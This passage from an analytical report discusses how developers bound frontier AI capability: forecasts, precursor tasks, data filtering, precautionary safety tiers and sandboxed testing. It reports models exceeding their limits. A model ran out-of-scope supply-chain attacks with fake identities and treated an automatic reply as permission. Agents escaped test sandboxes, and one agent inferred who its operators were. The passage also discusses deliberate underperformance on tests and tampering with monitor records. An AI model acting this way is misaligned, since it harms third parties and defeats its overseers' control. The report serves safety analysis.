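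The institute's own forecasts had the same problem later in the year. It spent five months building a harder practice network, Zero Energy, which has automated defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had solved it in every completed run. The test was somewhat easier than planned because a setup error started the models further inside the network than the researchers had intended, though still without login details, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

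AISI had been raising its forecasts all year and progress still exceeded them, according to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro. A forecaster who uses evidence well should revise down about as often as up. A run of upward revisions is therefore more worrying than one bad miss, because it suggests that the forecasts were consistently too low and that the next one may be as well.

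### Precursor tasks

Besides studying trends across models, a developer can look for precursors in the particular model it is training. A precursor is a milder ability that should appear before the dangerous one. For the ability to break into a well-defended company network without help, a precursor might be finding a known flaw in a short program. In the safety plans that Barnett and Thiergart describe, the developer works out how a future system could cause harm, decides which abilities would have to come first, designs tasks that require those abilities, and tests models on the tasks as they improve. If a model can do the tasks, the developer stops until stronger precautions are in place.

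The AI Security Institute uses a similar approach to decide how much testing a model needs. It starts with quick automated tests and follows up worrying results with longer ones, up to several weeks of work by outside experts. The institute considers it an open question how often the quick tests miss something the longer ones would find.

Precursor tests, like other easy tests, are only reassuring if the dangerous ability requires the milder one, and a system acting alone might find a route that no human would take. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that the milder ability has to appear early enough for somebody to notice it before the dangerous one arrives. They don't think anyone can currently justify assuming such a gap, because no method predicts how big it is or whether there is one. Both abilities could come from the same underlying improvement and arrive together.

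A model from Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, makes it possible to see how much the gap matters. They place dangers on a single scale from mild to severe, and take the most severe ability that any test detects as the estimate of how dangerous a system is. Tests are imperfect, so this estimate tends to fall below the truth. Let *r* be the rate at which tests detect abilities along the scale, and suppose it is constant. If a system has moved a distance *g* past the precursor, the probability that the tests have detected nothing at or above the precursor level is

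*e*^(−*rg*).

Let *g* be the whole gap between the precursor and the dangerous ability. If *rg* = 3, a system reaches the dangerous level unnoticed about 5% of the time. That rises to 22% if the gap is half as wide, and to 100% if there is no gap. A developer can compensate for a narrow gap with more sensitive tests, but only if they know it is narrow. Bova and colleagues accept that estimating *r* accurately will usually be difficult. They recommend dividing effort between tests near the current estimate and tests for more severe abilities, so that a sudden jump doesn't go undetected for long.

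The cyber results suggest that the gap between never solving a task and solving it reliably can be narrow. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy network on every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed. A developer who was waiting for occasional successes would have had no warning. Testing each new release isn't enough either. AISI points out that a later checkpoint of the same model can also bring a notable jump, as Mythos Preview's did on "Cooling Tower".

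A precursor test also has to run the model. Even an easy programming task might be unsafe to give the finished model, because the model itself could be dangerous. To set an upper limit on the model's capability before the first dangerous test, the developer needs precursor results from earlier checkpoints or smaller versions. Those results are reassuring only if the finished model isn't too much more capable than those versions.

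### What the training data left out

The remaining approach is to keep a model from learning the dangerous material, so that it has no such knowledge to reveal. If its training text contained nothing about making a virus spread more easily, that would be some reason to think it can't explain how, and this evidence is available before the run.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the best-known test of this idea. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of these threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas very little extra training is often enough to remove a model's trained refusals.

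However, the filtered models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it, so a model with a search tool could regain much of what the filter removed. Testers trying to measure a model's maximum capability would normally provide such tools, so filtering gives a much weaker upper bound for the model with its harness than for the model alone. The filtered models were also tiny by the standards of the leading companies. A larger model might work out some of the missing material from ordinary biology, which a developer can't remove without making the model useless to biologists.

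Filtering training data is even less useful against cyberattacks. A programmer who understands how software works already has most of what's needed to find its flaws, and no company is going to remove programming from its training data. A model also doesn't need to have read about an attack to carry it out. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that on Zero Energy the two Astra models "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". AISI hadn't seen this behaviour before. A list of what was in the training data therefore can't establish much of a limit on what such a system can do.

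### What makes an anchor good

A good anchor doesn't depend on the system's cooperation, is available before the run, and errs in a known direction. For containment, it should preferably err high, because an overestimate wastes money and time but an underestimate might let the system escape.

Training compute meets the first two criteria, since a model can't change how many operations went into training it and the developer knows the number in advance. But compute is a good guide only while training methods stay the same. When they improve, it underestimates the new model. The new model also can't influence trends from earlier models. Those trends underestimated capability in 2026, but they would overestimate it if progress slowed, and nobody can be sure beforehand which will happen. An estimate based on what was filtered out of the training data is too low whenever the model can look up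 or work out what it wasn't taught.

Of these anchors, precursor tasks seem the most likely to err on the side of caution. If the dangerous ability requires the milder one, a model will pass the test for the milder ability before it becomes dangerous, so the usual mistake is a false alarm. But precursor tasks are also the only anchor that a model could defeat by deliberately doing badly.

This is a good reason to use them together. Suppose a new model is trained with better methods and several times its predecessor's compute, but does worse on easy programming tasks. Something may have gone wrong in training, but the developer shouldn't treat the low score as a ceiling on the model's capability until they know why it did so badly.

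## Acting as if the system has any capability not yet ruled out

A developer that can't set a comfortable upper limit on a system's capability can instead assume that the system has every dangerous capability nobody has ruled out. This report calls such rules *structurally conservative* because they err on the safe side by design, whether or not anyone feels cautious at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have both used such rules, call them precautionary.

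### Choosing the default

Suppose a developer has tested a new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and the results are unclear. The model did better than its predecessor, but experts disagree about whether a beginner could do real damage with it. The developer's choice of protections then depends on the burden of proof. It will release the model with ordinary protections if strong ones apply only once someone has shown that a model is dangerous, and with strong protections if they apply until someone has shown that it isn't.

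The burden of proof matters most for models near a threshold, because the doubt lasts longest there. Anthropic reported in 2025 that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches the level of concern. In the meantime, the developer needs protections in place, and its default assumption about the model's capability determines which ones it uses.

The developer also has to choose a margin. Let *u* be the highest capability that nobody has ruled out, on the same scale as the true capability *c* and the strength of the protections *k*. With a margin *m*, the developer builds for

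*k* = *u* + *m*.

The true capability then stays within *k* as long as *u* is too low by at most *m*. So *m* must be at least as large as the likely error in *u*, and the cyber forecasts that failed in 2026 suggest this error can be large.

A developer can also score tests cautiously. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that writes software, explains that OpenAI counts refusals as successes when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. GPT-5.2-thinking declined 30% of the questions on one biology test. Counting those refusals as failures could have understated the model's knowledge.

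### Precautionary tiers in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic sorts its protections into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2, the baseline, includes training models to refuse dangerous requests about weapons and defending the weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 is meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. The relevant threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a model needs ASL-3 if it reaches this threshold or if the company has "not yet determined" that it is "sufficiently far below", so the company has to justify using the weaker protections.

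In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold but had improved on some stand-in tasks for biological weapons. Anthropic decided to protect its next, most advanced model more strongly regardless, because it wanted the protections ready before they became necessary and expected to need practice getting them right. Opus 4 then clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some of the tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. Anthropic said it might return to ASL-2 if further tests were reassuring.

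Anthropic also had to determine that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4, the next level up, so the precaution still required an upper bound on the model's capability. It replaced a bound that was hard to establish with a looser one, since it's easier to show that a model falls short of a distant threshold than of a near one. This approach stops working when models approach the highest level for which anyone has protections ready.

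OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can use a computer and connect to outside services. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the system could do this, but the company applied the protections for High. NTI, an outside organisation that works on biosecurity, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that new technologies call for.

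OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) announced that the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity too. It cited the speed of recent progress, with scores on capture-the-flag challenges rising from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Planning for High is a weaker commitment than treating a model as High, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex did not reach that level.

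On 5 February 2026 OpenAI treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cyber for the first time. OpenAI started from past incidents that had caused severe harm, each of which had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. It matched each skill with a test and set a "canary" threshold on it. As in Righetti's argument about easy tests, a model that misses any threshold probably isn't High, but passing all three doesn't prove that a model is High. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out that it was High.

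The rule still depends on a sharp cutoff. GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which OpenAI tests with CVE-Bench. It scored 87% on that test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges, so the difference is about one challenge. The company also looks at other evidence, but a canary threshold is still a cutoff on a noisy measure, only set lower than the threshold it is meant to protect.

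OpenAI used the same "cannot rule out" reasoning one level higher, at Critical, for GPT-6 Astra in August 2026.

### How small a chance is enough

Nobody can rule out a capability with certainty, so a developer needs some idea of how unlikely it has to be. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that the system has the capability, *H* the harm to expect if it does and the developer takes no precaution, and *C* the cost of the precaution. The developer should treat the system as capable when

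*pH* > *C*,

which is the same as *p* > *C*/*H*.

Suppose the precaution costs $5 million and the expected harm is $1 billion. Then *C*/*H* is 1/200, so a probability above 0.5% is enough to justify the precaution. A developer who is 98% sure that the model can't do the dangerous thing should still protect against it, because the remaining 2% is four times that threshold. On this view, "ruled out" means that *p* has fallen below *C*/*H*, a standard that gets stricter as the possible harm grows.

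The rule assumes that the precaution prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only a fraction *e*, the condition becomes

*p* > *C*/(*eH*).

A filter that stops half the harm therefore needs a probability above 1%, twice as high as before.

Nobody has measured the numbers in this calculation. *H* is the probability that somebody would use the capability to do damage, multiplied by the size of that damage. A 10% chance of $10 billion in damage would make *H* $1 billion. If the chance were 1%, *H* would be $100 million, the threshold would rise from 0.5% to 5%, and the developer with 2% doubt should leave the precaution out. The decision would change because of a different guess about how many people would try to misuse the model and how many would succeed, even though the model is the same.

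*p* is no easier to estimate. A weather forecaster can check whether it rains on about 2% of the days with a 2% forecast, but a developer has one new model to assess and may never learn whether it had the capability. Two experts could look at the same results and put the chance at 0.3% and 3%, with no record of past cases to show which of them is better calibrated.

The rule is still useful when *p* is far from the threshold. If a model has passed every canary test, the developer puts *p* at 20%, and the threshold is 0.5%, the estimate of *H* could be 40 times too high before the decision changed. This is probably why precautionary filters have been fairly easy to justify. A long pause in development is much harder to justify on the same evidence because *C* is much larger. If a pause costs $5 billion and *H* is $1 billion, no probability is high enough to justify it.

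The rule also becomes unhelpful when the harm is close to unlimited. If *H* is the end of civilisation, almost any *p* above zero would justify almost any precaution, and no company could release anything. Somebody then has to judge which small probabilities to take seriously, because the formula can't settle that.

### Protections that work whatever the score

A precautionary tier still depends on a test, at least to rule out the tier above. A stronger version of the approach is to choose protections that don't depend on the capability measurement at all, as the safety case for a coding agent in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* tries to do. In that case, a fictional company called RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people and wants an agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

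The RobotCorp team began with a safety case published by Google DeepMind, which argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro can't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) lays out the argument. To cause such harm, a model would need to be both as stealthy as a top human and aware of its own situation, and tests on stand-in tasks suggest that Gemini isn't both. The team found gaps in this argument that it couldn't close. A model that recognised the tests could deliberately underperform. The harness might give the agent memory and tools that made it stealthier than the model in the tests. An agent might also do damage openly, too fast for anyone to react.

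So the team switched to relying mostly on controls. The robots have hard limits on their physical output that the agent's code can't override. When reviewing the code, the team assumes an adversary who programs at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole review process, and can spread an attack over many small changes. Several different tools check each change. Another analysis covers the agent's entire history to find attacks that no single change would reveal. Two people also review safety-relevant changes, at first without seeing the agent's explanations.

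The company would then plant harmful changes and count how many the process catches, while keeping false alarms to a rate its programmers can tolerate. This tests the protections instead of the model, and it should be much safer because people can write the planted changes themselves.

This approach doesn't get rid of *c* entirely, because the team also assumes that the adversary can't alter the systems that do the checking, and a good enough hacker might. That assumption still puts a ceiling on the agent's capability, although a narrower one than "can't do severe harm". The physical limits are more reliable, because a motor's maximum force is the same whoever wrote the software, but most AI products have no motor to limit.

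The example is also unfinished. The target is a probability below 1 in 10,000 of unacceptable harm over three months, where unacceptable means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The team acknowledges that it didn't derive the figure from anything and hasn't yet gathered the evidence for the controls. It ended up changing the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on the controls. That seems like the right response to a case with no evidence yet, but it means nobody has shown that the approach works.

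### A margin of 500 that failed

A large margin can fail if it is based on an estimate of the wrong thing. On 13 March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men the first human doses of TGN1412, an antibody for treating leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. It activates immune cells called T cells by binding to their CD28 receptor. Within minutes, the men began reacting severely as their immune cells flooded their bodies with inflammatory signals. All six went to intensive care, and *Living in LALA land* notes that some had permanent injuries.

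Attarwala (2010), in *TGN1412*, reports that monkeys had tolerated 50 mg per kilogram of body weight every week for four weeks, and that the volunteers received 0.1 mg per kilogram, which is 500 times less. The usual adjustment for the difference in body size between monkeys and people would make this factor smaller, though still large.

The researchers had chosen these monkeys because the antibody binds to their CD28 about as strongly as to ours. But according to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, the reaction came from effector memory T cells, which carry CD28 in humans but not in the test monkeys. Nobody knew this in 2006. *Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* recounts that researchers proposed this mechanism only in 2010, after two earlier explanations, contamination and a slight difference in the receptor,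 had failed. The mechanism may not fully explain the reaction, since the other end of the antibody also seems to have contributed.

So the monkeys could have tolerated any dose without revealing this danger. A small enough dose would have been safe for the volunteers, but the monkey data couldn't show how small. Dividing by 500 makes sense if people might be several times more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, but this harmful effect didn't occur in monkeys at all.

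Attarwala is inconsistent about how the researchers chose the dose. In the text, Attarwala mentions an approach that starts from the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, but in the paper's list of lessons describes using a fraction of the dose that caused no harm in animals, and calls that calculation "dangerously wrong". An AI developer can similarly start from what earlier models failed to do and add a margin, or start from the least capability that could cause harm in a given setting and stay below it. The second approach relies less on the new model resembling the old ones.

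An AI developer makes the monkey researchers' mistake if it measures the margin in the wrong units. Suppose earlier models could break into a network only by exploiting known flaws, and the developer builds a sandbox that would hold a model ten times better at that. This margin doesn't cover a model that discovers new flaws in the sandbox software, because that is a different skill, which the earlier scores didn't measure. This is a good reason to combine a margin with limits that don't depend on how an attack works, such as having no internet connection.

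The monkeys had released low levels of the same inflammatory signals, and the researchers had noted in their own documents that such a reaction was possible. Despite these small warnings, they dosed the six men in quick succession, and the first was already ill when the last received the drug. They may have thought the other precautions were unnecessary because they trusted the safety margin.

### When the doubt never ends

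One objection to precautionary tiers is that "we cannot rule it out" can become permanent. OpenAI pointed out that it had used almost the same sentence about lacking definitive evidence for ChatGPT agent and then for GPT-5. By February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". Anthropic's ASL-3 protections were also provisional at first, but in 2026 the blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they should continue to apply to all of the company's models.

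Better tests haven't resolved the doubt. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), an Italian news report, describes Anthropic's view that the available biology tests can neither rule out a high risk nor prove one. If a label applies to every new model, it can no longer be used to identify the more dangerous ones. It may also weaken the incentive to find out, since a developer that already has the protections in place gains little from an expensive study that would probably confirm they are needed.

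The main reply is that a precaution isn't necessarily a mistake just because it lasts. Each new model tends to be more capable than the last, so *p* has probably risen since 2025, while the protections have probably become less burdensome as developers gained experience with them. Developers also haven't applied the precaution to every model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, which it tested alongside Opus 4, did not approach the threshold, and OpenAI tested GPT-5.2-Codex and rated it below High in cybersecurity.

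A precaution that nothing could lift is a rule for all models, not a response to uncertainty about one, and the developer should defend it as a rule. A developer can avoid adopting such a rule unintentionally by writing down in advance which result would move a model to a lower tier, and by when it expects to have that result.

### What the precautions cost

A precaution also burdens people who mean no harm. Anthropic's filters for Opus 4 are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of material about weapons. The filters use extra computing power, and Anthropic accepts that they will inevitably block some legitimate work. To block less of it, Anthropic aimed the filters at long chains of assistance, so they aren't designed to block single facts such as the chemical formula of sarin. It also lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions.

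The problem is worse in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers need much the same knowledge. Someone who asks a model to find flaws in software may want to fix or exploit them. OpenAI says no system could completely prevent cyber misuse without "severely impacting defensive uses". If filters keep defenders from finding flaws, some of those flaws will stay open for attackers who have other tools. The precaution then causes some of the harm it was supposed to prevent, so *C* includes a share of *H*.

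This is a reason not to estimate *C* from the company's own expenses. It also favours precautions that distinguish between users over refusing everyone. One example is the programme OpenAI announced for giving vetted defenders more access. The decision rule already includes costs, so this isn't an argument against precaution itself.

### Competition and the abandoned pause

These precautions are harder to sustain when competitors don't take them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the company's set of voluntary rules for dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the policy's original commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0, which no longer contained that unilateral pledge.

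Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who argued that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that, under the new policy, the company would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was as good or better. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, added that if one developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

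Kaplan's argument is about *e*, the fraction of the harm that a precaution prevents. If attackers can use a rival's model, one company's pause might prevent only a tenth of the harm. Even for a precaution that costs only 1/200 of *H*, the required probability then rises from 0.5% to 5%, and a pause costs much more than 1/200 of *H*. This reasoning is hard to fault for a single company, but if every company reasons the same way about the others, together they may drop precautions that would have been worthwhile if all of them had kept them. The company also has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own, which requires another capability measurement.

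Besides competition, uncertainty about what the models could do was a reason for the change. TuttoTech reports that Anthropic's models had come near critical thresholds without anyone being able to say whether they had crossed them, which made the thresholds hard to use as red lines. This uncertainty is a particular problem for a pledge to pause. If the pledge requires proof of danger, it may never take effect, but if it applies whenever nobody can rule the danger out, the company might have to pause most of the time. A company can switch on filters because of a doubt, but a pause is too disruptive to start on that basis.

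According to thezvi, who reads the new policy as a plan that Anthropic can change whenever it likes, many outside observers thought the company had broken its commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does list four further versions by 8 July. But the new policy kept the tiers even though it dropped the pledge, and Anthropic later paused without one. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, so competition doesn't always prevent a pause. However, this pause covers general release, whereas the old pledge also covered development, and a company that pauses by choice can also choose when to resume.

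## Building the test environment before the capability is known

A company that pauses a model's release usually keeps testing it, and must build a safe place to do so before it has a capability score. Containment is one way to do this without first estimating the system's true capability, *c*. A system with nothing valuable within its reach can't do much harm, however capable it is.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of an AI agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Anthropic thinks better training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage keeps growing as models become more capable and get more access. That assessment is about everyday products. In a capability test, the tester deliberately raises the likelihood by switching the safeguards off and telling the model to attack, so most of the protection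 has to come from limiting the damage.

The difficulty is that nearly every limit also takes away something a real attacker would have.

### The internet connection

Internet access is probably the most important choice. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute allowed it in its July cyber test to make the test realistic. Mathur reports that AISI kept the internet off in every run on Zero Energy, its hardened practice network.

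Both Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access by building or repairing the tools they needed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A weaker model that depends on downloading a tool would have been stuck. So cutting off internet access may hide less of a strong model's ability than of a weak one's, and a strong model is also more dangerous to connect. These are reasons to stop allowing internet access as models improve, although a strong model might still work faster with it.

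One compromise is an allowlist, which lets the model contact only listed addresses. The model gets some of its tools and mostly cannot reach strangers. But the permitted connection runs through software that may itself have flaws. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) recounts that the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in 2026 did so through the only outside connection they were allowed.

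Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA*, a Spanish-language news report, describes a proposal to open the test environment in stages. Testers would begin with simulated networks and copied services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. They would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with a person approving certain actions. This seems sensible, but each move up a stage depends on a score from a more restricted one, where the model had less opportunity to show what it could do.

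### Safeguards on or off

A filter that blocks attack code protects outsiders even if the sandbox fails. Testers who switch it off to measure the model's full ability lose that second layer of protection during the test in which the model makes its strongest attempts at an attack.

This makes it risky to choose the safeguards and the internet connection separately. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* points out that AISI's July test combined open internet access with reduced safeguards. That setup is realistic because it is close to what a criminal who stole a model's weights would have, but it leaves very little to stop the model from affecting the public. In Zero Energy, AISI disabled the safeguards but kept the internet off.

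A tester could also run one test with the safeguards off in a closed environment, to measure ability, and another with the safeguards on and more access, to see how the released product behaves. Neither would measure what the model could do with internet access and without safeguards, so the tester would have to estimate that from the two results.

### Practice networks

Testers can have a model attack a practice network that they own. AISI built one, called Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. The models had to take administrative control of the research section's Windows systems. In the median run, GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and used $168 of computing, compared with 42.6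 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Help Net Security lists how the network differs from a real one. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to alarms. The network had no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that most companies accumulate. AISI also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines.

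Because of these differences, a contained test can overstate an ability as well as understate it. The network had no defenders and lacked a protection, which made it easier to attack than a well-run company's. But it also had no careless employees or forgotten servers, which may have made it harder to attack than an ordinary company's. Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team.

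Containment limits the consequences of mistakes such as the setup error that gave the models a better starting position. The network had no internet connection, so the error made the score harder to interpret but didn't put anyone at risk. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation inside the next version and to test models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

Practice targets also have to be unmistakably fictional. In a test that the company Irregular ran on an OpenAI model, a target's made-up name happened to match a real web address, and the environment was accidentally connected to the internet. The model attacked the real site, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Either mistake alone would probably have been harmless.

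### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous materials

In chemistry and biology, testers can limit the harm by choosing what to ask. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, earlier tests used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem asks about processes with both good and bad uses. One example is protein synthesis, which could make a useful material or a harmful one.

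Scale tested about 30 leading models on the questions, without anyone having to handle a dangerous substance or ask for a weapon. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%.

The drawback is that the test provides little evidence about the last steps. A model can describe a synthesis correctly and still be no help to a beginner whose experiment keeps failing. It might also be much more accurate about the harmless uses of a process than the harmful ones, because more people write about the harmless uses. Checking how well the stand-in predicts the real danger would also require results on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was meant to avoid.

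### Astra on a simulated internet

Turning off the internet creates another problem if testers want to know whether a model will attack systems it wasn't told to attack. In a sealed practice network with nothing out of bounds, every model would get a perfect score for staying in bounds. AISI therefore simulated the outside world as well.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release and published the results on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes the test. AISI gave the model a security exercise with a defined scope, inside a simulation that also contained software projects outside that scope. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters designed to block such attacks.

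Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers, posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews, and delivered malicious code to the projects.

AISI then narrowed the instructions, limiting the exercise to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation. It often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

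The comparison between models is the most useful part of the result, because all three faced the same kind of simulation. But a completed attack requires the model both to try and to succeed:

P(completed) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries).

Astra's completion rate of 29.2% could mean that it tried in 29.2% of runs and always succeeded, or that it tried in 58.4% and succeeded half the time. GPT-5.5's rate of zero could mean that it never tried or that it wasn't good enough to finish. So the rise from model to model may reflect growing ability as well as a growing tendency to ignore limits, and we can't separate the two using completion rates alone.

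The results also don't show how often Astra would do this in the real world. A person might have simply refused its request for permission, and a simulated developer may be easier or harder to fool than a real one. AISI considers the main limitation to be that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. It concluded only that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation. That possibility is still a good reason to use stricter containment, because testers have to prepare for what a model might do and don't need an exact rate to do so.

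AISI used earlier incidents to design the test. It thinks this method is promising but can miss kinds of misbehaviour that no previous model has shown.

### Watching the run and stopping it

Live monitoring lets testers leave more of the environment open, because they can step in before an action does harm. Anthropic added it after its models reached outside systems during tests. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier that looks for a model aggressively probing or trying to escape the test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

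Automation matters here because an agent's failures may unfold faster than responders can react, a risk that participants at a NIST workshop warned about, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Disconnecting one computer may also not be enough to stop an agent. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* explains that an agent may have access to several tools and services, so the tester may also need to cancel its passwords and keys.

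In a cyber test, though, the model is supposed to probe aggressively. The monitor has to tell an attack on the practice network from an attack on the sandbox around it, and it will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a model would succeed in 40 of 100 runs, and the monitor wrongly stops a quarter of all runs before they finish. If the stopped runs are typical, counting them as failures lowers the score to about 30%, while leaving them out keeps it at about 40%. But they probably aren't typical, since the most inventive attacks are the most likely to look like an escape.

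The monitor also needs protection from the system it watches. Eurasia Review points out that a second AI model can help spot suspicious behaviour only if the first can't rewrite the records that the second relies on. A system that is good enough at hacking might manage this, so the tester again needs some idea of *c*.

### How strong is the sandbox?

A sandbox is made of software, so its strength depends on how good the attacker is at finding software flaws. A cyber test measures the same skill, so *k*, the highest capability the containment would hold, is hard to estimate for the same reasons as *c*.

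The obvious way to test a sandbox is to have someone try to escape it. In March, AISI (2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how well AI agents can escape sandboxes. It tests the strength of one sandbox by placing it inside another. In July, the institute described using leading models to search its own research platform for configuration mistakes.

Let *r* be the capability of the strongest person or model that tried and failed to break out. If that person or model tried hard enough, the tester has some reason to think that *k* is greater than *r*. But the new model may be more capable than anyone or anything that has tried so far, and the tester needs *k* to be at least *c*. A sandbox that has held every earlier model could fail as suddenly as Zero Energy's defences did against GPT-6 Astra.

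Using the new model would make *r* equal to *c*, but the tester would then be asking a system of unknown capability to attack its own container. US guidance from October 2026 recommends having both people and AI systems attack the controls before anyone relies on them. It adds that testers should use AI systems for this only where out-of-scope actions "could not result in harm to critical systems." This condition is reasonable, but meeting it requires some containment that the tester already trusts.

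Sandboxes can also leak information to the agents inside them. In April, AISI reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures. The agent hadn't escaped, but knowledge of the operators could help a more capable system manipulate them.

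### What AISI changed

After its July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised to make three changes before resuming them: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring, and a reassessment of how it designs the tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI announced that it had made all three with help from the NCSC and could resume most of its testing. It called this the first phase of the work. According to Eurasia Review, the new controls include more layers of network isolation, and AISI doesn't assume any single layer is enough.

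Layers help a great deal against ordinary failures. Suppose a test environment has three, and an escape attempt gets past each one 10% of the time. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them once in a thousand times. Now suppose there is also a 2% chance that the model is good enough to defeat all three whenever it tries. The probability that an attempt succeeds becomes

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001 ≈ 0.021,

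or about 2.1%. Nearly all of this comes from doubt about the model's capability, and a fourth layer of the same kind would barely reduce it. A layer that works differently, such as keeping anything valuable off the connected machines, might reduce it much more.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed on 12 October. The institute wants to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal technical standards, but isn't trying to impose requirements. On the same day, the UK government said it would amend its planned cyber security bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

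### The American practices

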